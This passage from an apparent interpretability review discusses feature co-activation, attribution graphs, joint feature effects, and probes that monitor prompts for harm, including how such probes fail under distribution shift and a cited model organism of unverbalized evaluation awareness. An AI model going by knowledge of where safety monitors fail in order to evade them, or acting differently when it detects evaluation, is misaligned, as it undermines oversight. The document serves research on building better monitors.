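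The modules still influenced the answers in the steering tests, which used a different question format without examples. This does not show that their features would also have correlated in that format. Steering a whole module also does not test the links between the features inside it. Testing a link would require changing the earlier feature and measuring the later one.

Deng and colleagues compared modules with single features. Using only the most influential feature for each country and relation, they achieved 83% for concepts or relations alone and 75% for both together. A group works better than one feature, but a fairer test of co-activation would compare each module with an equally large group of influential features chosen without regard to correlation.

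### Graphs of influence

Attribution graphs trace influence more directly. Lindsey and colleagues used them to follow the chain from features for particular dangers to refusal. The method replaces the model's MLP layers with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate what those layers compute. It also holds the attention patterns at the values they took on the prompt. The influence of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then simply

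$$a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct paths between them.

Each graph describes a single input, but a correlation summarizes many, so a researcher comparing contexts could build graphs for many matched prompts and compare the weights $w_{s \to t}$. These can differ between contexts because the attention patterns differ. Comparing the products $a_s w_{s \to t}$ would mix changes in the path with changes in the activity of $s$. The graphs also don't show why attention changed, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. They are hard to read too, because, as Deng and colleagues note, a graph can have hundreds of densely connected nodes, which researchers usually have to group by hand.

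Winnicki and colleagues combine the two approaches in the second half of their biology map. Alongside their co-occurrence graph, they built a mechanism graph for the same biology features. They placed one SAE at layer 20 of a Gemma model and another at layer 21, with a transcoder of about 16,000 units between them. A feature at layer 20 is linked to one at layer 21 if a transcoder unit reads from the first feature's direction and writes to the second's. These links form a fixed library of possible paths. For a given sentence, the graph shows only the paths whose first feature, transcoder unit and second feature are all active.

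This pairing could help interpret a changed correlation. If two features often occur together but no path connects them, a shared source is more likely. This evidence is limited because the mechanism graph covers only one step between two layers, and influence may take another route. A link in the sentence graph can also disappear when a feature is inactive, even if the path is intact. Winnicki and colleagues did not test the links by intervention, and they name attribution-based links as the most important next step.

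### When two features act jointly

Features at the same layer and token can't influence each other, but they may still have a joint effect on the output. If $g$ is some measure of the output, such as the log-odds of a refusal, the joint effect of A and B is

$$\Delta_{AB} = g(\text{both}) - g(\text{A only}) - g(\text{B only}) + g(\text{neither})$$

It is zero if the two effects simply add up.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how much such joint effects matter. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one position and removed random subsets, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. They tested 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, using 256 to fit a prediction and 128 to check it. They did this for six behaviours, such as copying a word or recalling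 a fact, in three models.

Adding up the individual effects predicted the ranking of the held-out subsets with an average rank correlation of 0.978, and including pairs raised it to 0.996. Pairs mattered more when the researchers combined steering directions on difficult exam questions, where including them raised the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779. The researchers did not compare contexts, but one could calculate $\Delta_{AB}$ for the same pair in plain questions and in role-play.

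How often two features activate together is a poor guide to whether they have a joint effect. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) added products of feature strengths to an SAE's decoder, so that "star" and "coffee" together can contribute a direction for "Starbucks" that neither contributes alone. The learned weights for these products had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the features occurred together, compared with 0.82 for the covariances of ordinary SAE features. The product weights describe how the SAE reconstructs activations, though steering along the learned directions also moved the output towards the combined meaning.

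### Warning that a probe is out of range

A probe can work well on one kind of text and fail on another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that, in a purpose-built model, one direction predicted a marker in the model's output with an AUROC of 0.931 on a set of hard reasoning tasks but did worse than chance on real conversations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes an earlier finding that probes for malicious prompts relied on instructional phrasing and trigger words. Simple word-count classifiers did as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of text.

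Changed correlations could warn of such failures before anyone has labelled the new text. For a linear probe with weights $w$, the variance of the score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = w^\top \Sigma\, w$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. Suppose the score is the sum of two features, each with a variance of 1 on harmless text, and a researcher sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts trigger it. If the correlation between the features rises from 0 to 0.8, the standard deviation of the score rises from 1.41 to 1.90. About 4% of harmless prompts then trigger the probe, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve, even though neither feature's average has changed.

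In this example, however, monitoring the spread of the probe's score would be enough. A full correlation matrix is more useful for steering, because a steering vector's side effects may depend on features it was not meant to affect. If those features occur with the steered one in a new context, the vector needs another test there. Detecting this change requires many prompts, because one conversation provides too little data to estimate a correlation matrix.

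An unfamiliar pattern doesn't prove that a probe has failed. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) transferred safety probes between models and calculated how much of each new concept's probe direction lay in the space covered by a set of existing probes. For privacy violations, the share was only 1.4%. Transfer restricted to that space gave an AUROC of about 0.68 in both target models, while mapping the full activations gave 0.95 and 0.93. The low share correctly indicated that the existing probes did not cover the concept, but it was not a good reason to discard the probe.

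Missing a change in meaning is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. A direction can change meaning, as in the conversation about chakras, while its correlations with other features stay the same, so a warning based on correlations would miss the change. Such warnings are therefore best used to decide which contexts to check with labelled examples.

### Ordinary features in unusual combinations

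An input may be unusual only because of how its features combine. A harmful request is common in a safety test, and so is an answer without a refusal, but the two together are what a monitor should catch. One way to find unusual combinations without labels is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the normal correlations into account:

$$D^2 = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the averages and covariances of the features on normal text. Suppose two features normally have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, $D^2$ is 2.4. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, $D^2$ is 45, although each value is still only 1.5 standard deviations from its average. If the two features are jointly Gaussian, only one normal input in a thousand has a $D^2$ above 13.8. SAE features are too sparse for that threshold to apply directly, and the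 inverse of $\Sigma$ is unreliable for thousands of features, so the method suits a few common features or feature groups.

With labelled examples, a quadratic probe can learn which combinations matter. It adds pairwise products to a linear probe:

$$s = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i + \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, z_i z_j$$

The $z_i$ can be SAE features or the individual numbers in an activation. The rule from the earlier example, that exactly one of H and R is active, can be written as $H + R - 2HR$, which a quadratic probe can represent exactly.

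The main difficulty is the number of weights. The activations of Gemma 3 27B have 5,376 dimensions, which form more than 14 million distinct pairs. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, reduced the quadratic part to a weighted sum of 64 squares:

$$\sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_r\, (z^\top u_r)^2$$

This probe needs about 344,000 weights and still contains products of all pairs. Training starts with a linear probe, which is then frozen, and adds terms up to the fifth degree one at a time. A monitor can stop after the linear part when the answer is clear and calculate the other terms only for doubtful prompts.

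They tested the probes on harmful and harmless prompts, many of which were written to mislead a safety system. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts flagged:

| Model | Linear | Squares and pairs only | Up to fifth degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7 | 87.1 | 88.1 |
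| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.8 | 84.5 |

Most gains were around one point, and Qwen's were close to zero. The gains were larger for some kinds of harm. In Gemma, the full probe was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear one on prompts about private information and on prompts involving social stereotypes. On ToxicChat, a separate collection of user prompts, the F1 score rose from 46 to 58, and the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged fell from 12.5% to 8.0%.

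As with other non-linear probes, these gains don't show that correlations between features differ between harmful and harmless prompts. Oldfield and colleagues also averaged the activations over each prompt before multiplying them, so a product can be large even if its two parts were never active on the same token. Each pair's contribution is easy to calculate but usually tiny. For a request to build a nuclear bomb, the strongest pairs added about 0.005 each to a score of 18.11. The researchers suggest using SAE features instead, which might make the pairs easier to interpret.

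Lee and Kondor found much larger gains when the label depended on a combination of features. In artificial data where the label was whether two signs matched, a linear probe was right 50% of the time and a quadratic probe 100%. To detect whether a subject and verb agree in number, they trained linear probes for simple grammatical properties on each word, then combined the scores. In three small Pythia models, adding a single product of two weighted sums of these scores to the linear terms raised the AUROC by 17 to 20 percentage points. A full quadratic probe did worse because it overfitted, and probes that modeled interactions in the raw activations did worse still.

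Another of their tests closely matches the example of H and R. The probe had to detect mismatches, where the model either answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. A linear combination of a risk score and a refusal score reached an AUROC of 0.906, and adding the product of the two scores raised it to 0.976. The linear result is surprisingly high for a rule of this kind, probably because one type of mismatch was much more common than the other.

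### Grouping features into larger units

Co-activation can also group related features that have unhelpful labels. None of the modules that Deng and colleagues extracted from prompts about Spain had a feature whose description mentioned Spain, so a keyword search would have missed these modules. Winnicki and colleagues instead group features by the similarity of their descriptions, and merge each group into a single node when a mechanism graph becomes too dense to read.

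*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) splits the activity of MLP neurons into a table of neuron groups and a table of how strongly each input uses each group. Features built from these groups steered Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 better than either SAE features or a direction calculated as the difference between two averages.

A group of features found in one context may not work in another. In the verb task, Deng and colleagues steered the model best with modules extracted separately for each combination of verb and relation. Modules shared across prompts were good enough for the country and translation tasks. Before using a group in role-play, a researcher could check whether it also appears there and whether removing it has the same effect as in plain questions.

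### When averages are enough

There is a good case for simpler tools that use only averages. A difference-of-means probe, like the one Nguyen and colleagues used, needs hardly any training, while estimating changes in millions of correlations takes thousands of matched prompts. The linear probes of Oldfield and colleagues came within about 1.5 points of the best alternative on the main benchmark, and Ma and colleagues could predict most effects by adding up the effects of single features. Real changes of context usually shift many averages too, so a monitor that tracks averages may detect the change.

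The reply is that averages miss the cases where a combination of features matters. The gains for mismatched responses and for combined steering directions are too large to dismiss. But they mostly come from adding a few product terms to familiar linear methods, and none of these studies needed a complete correlation matrix for each context.

That favours starting with averages and adding feature pairs when there is a specific reason to expect them to matter. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares a difference-of-means probe, a trained linear probe and a small neural network on medical answers, all at the same layer. If the neural network does much better, the layer holds information that a linear direction misses. A quadratic probe can then test whether feature pairs account for the gap, ideally on contexts that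 none of the probes saw in training.
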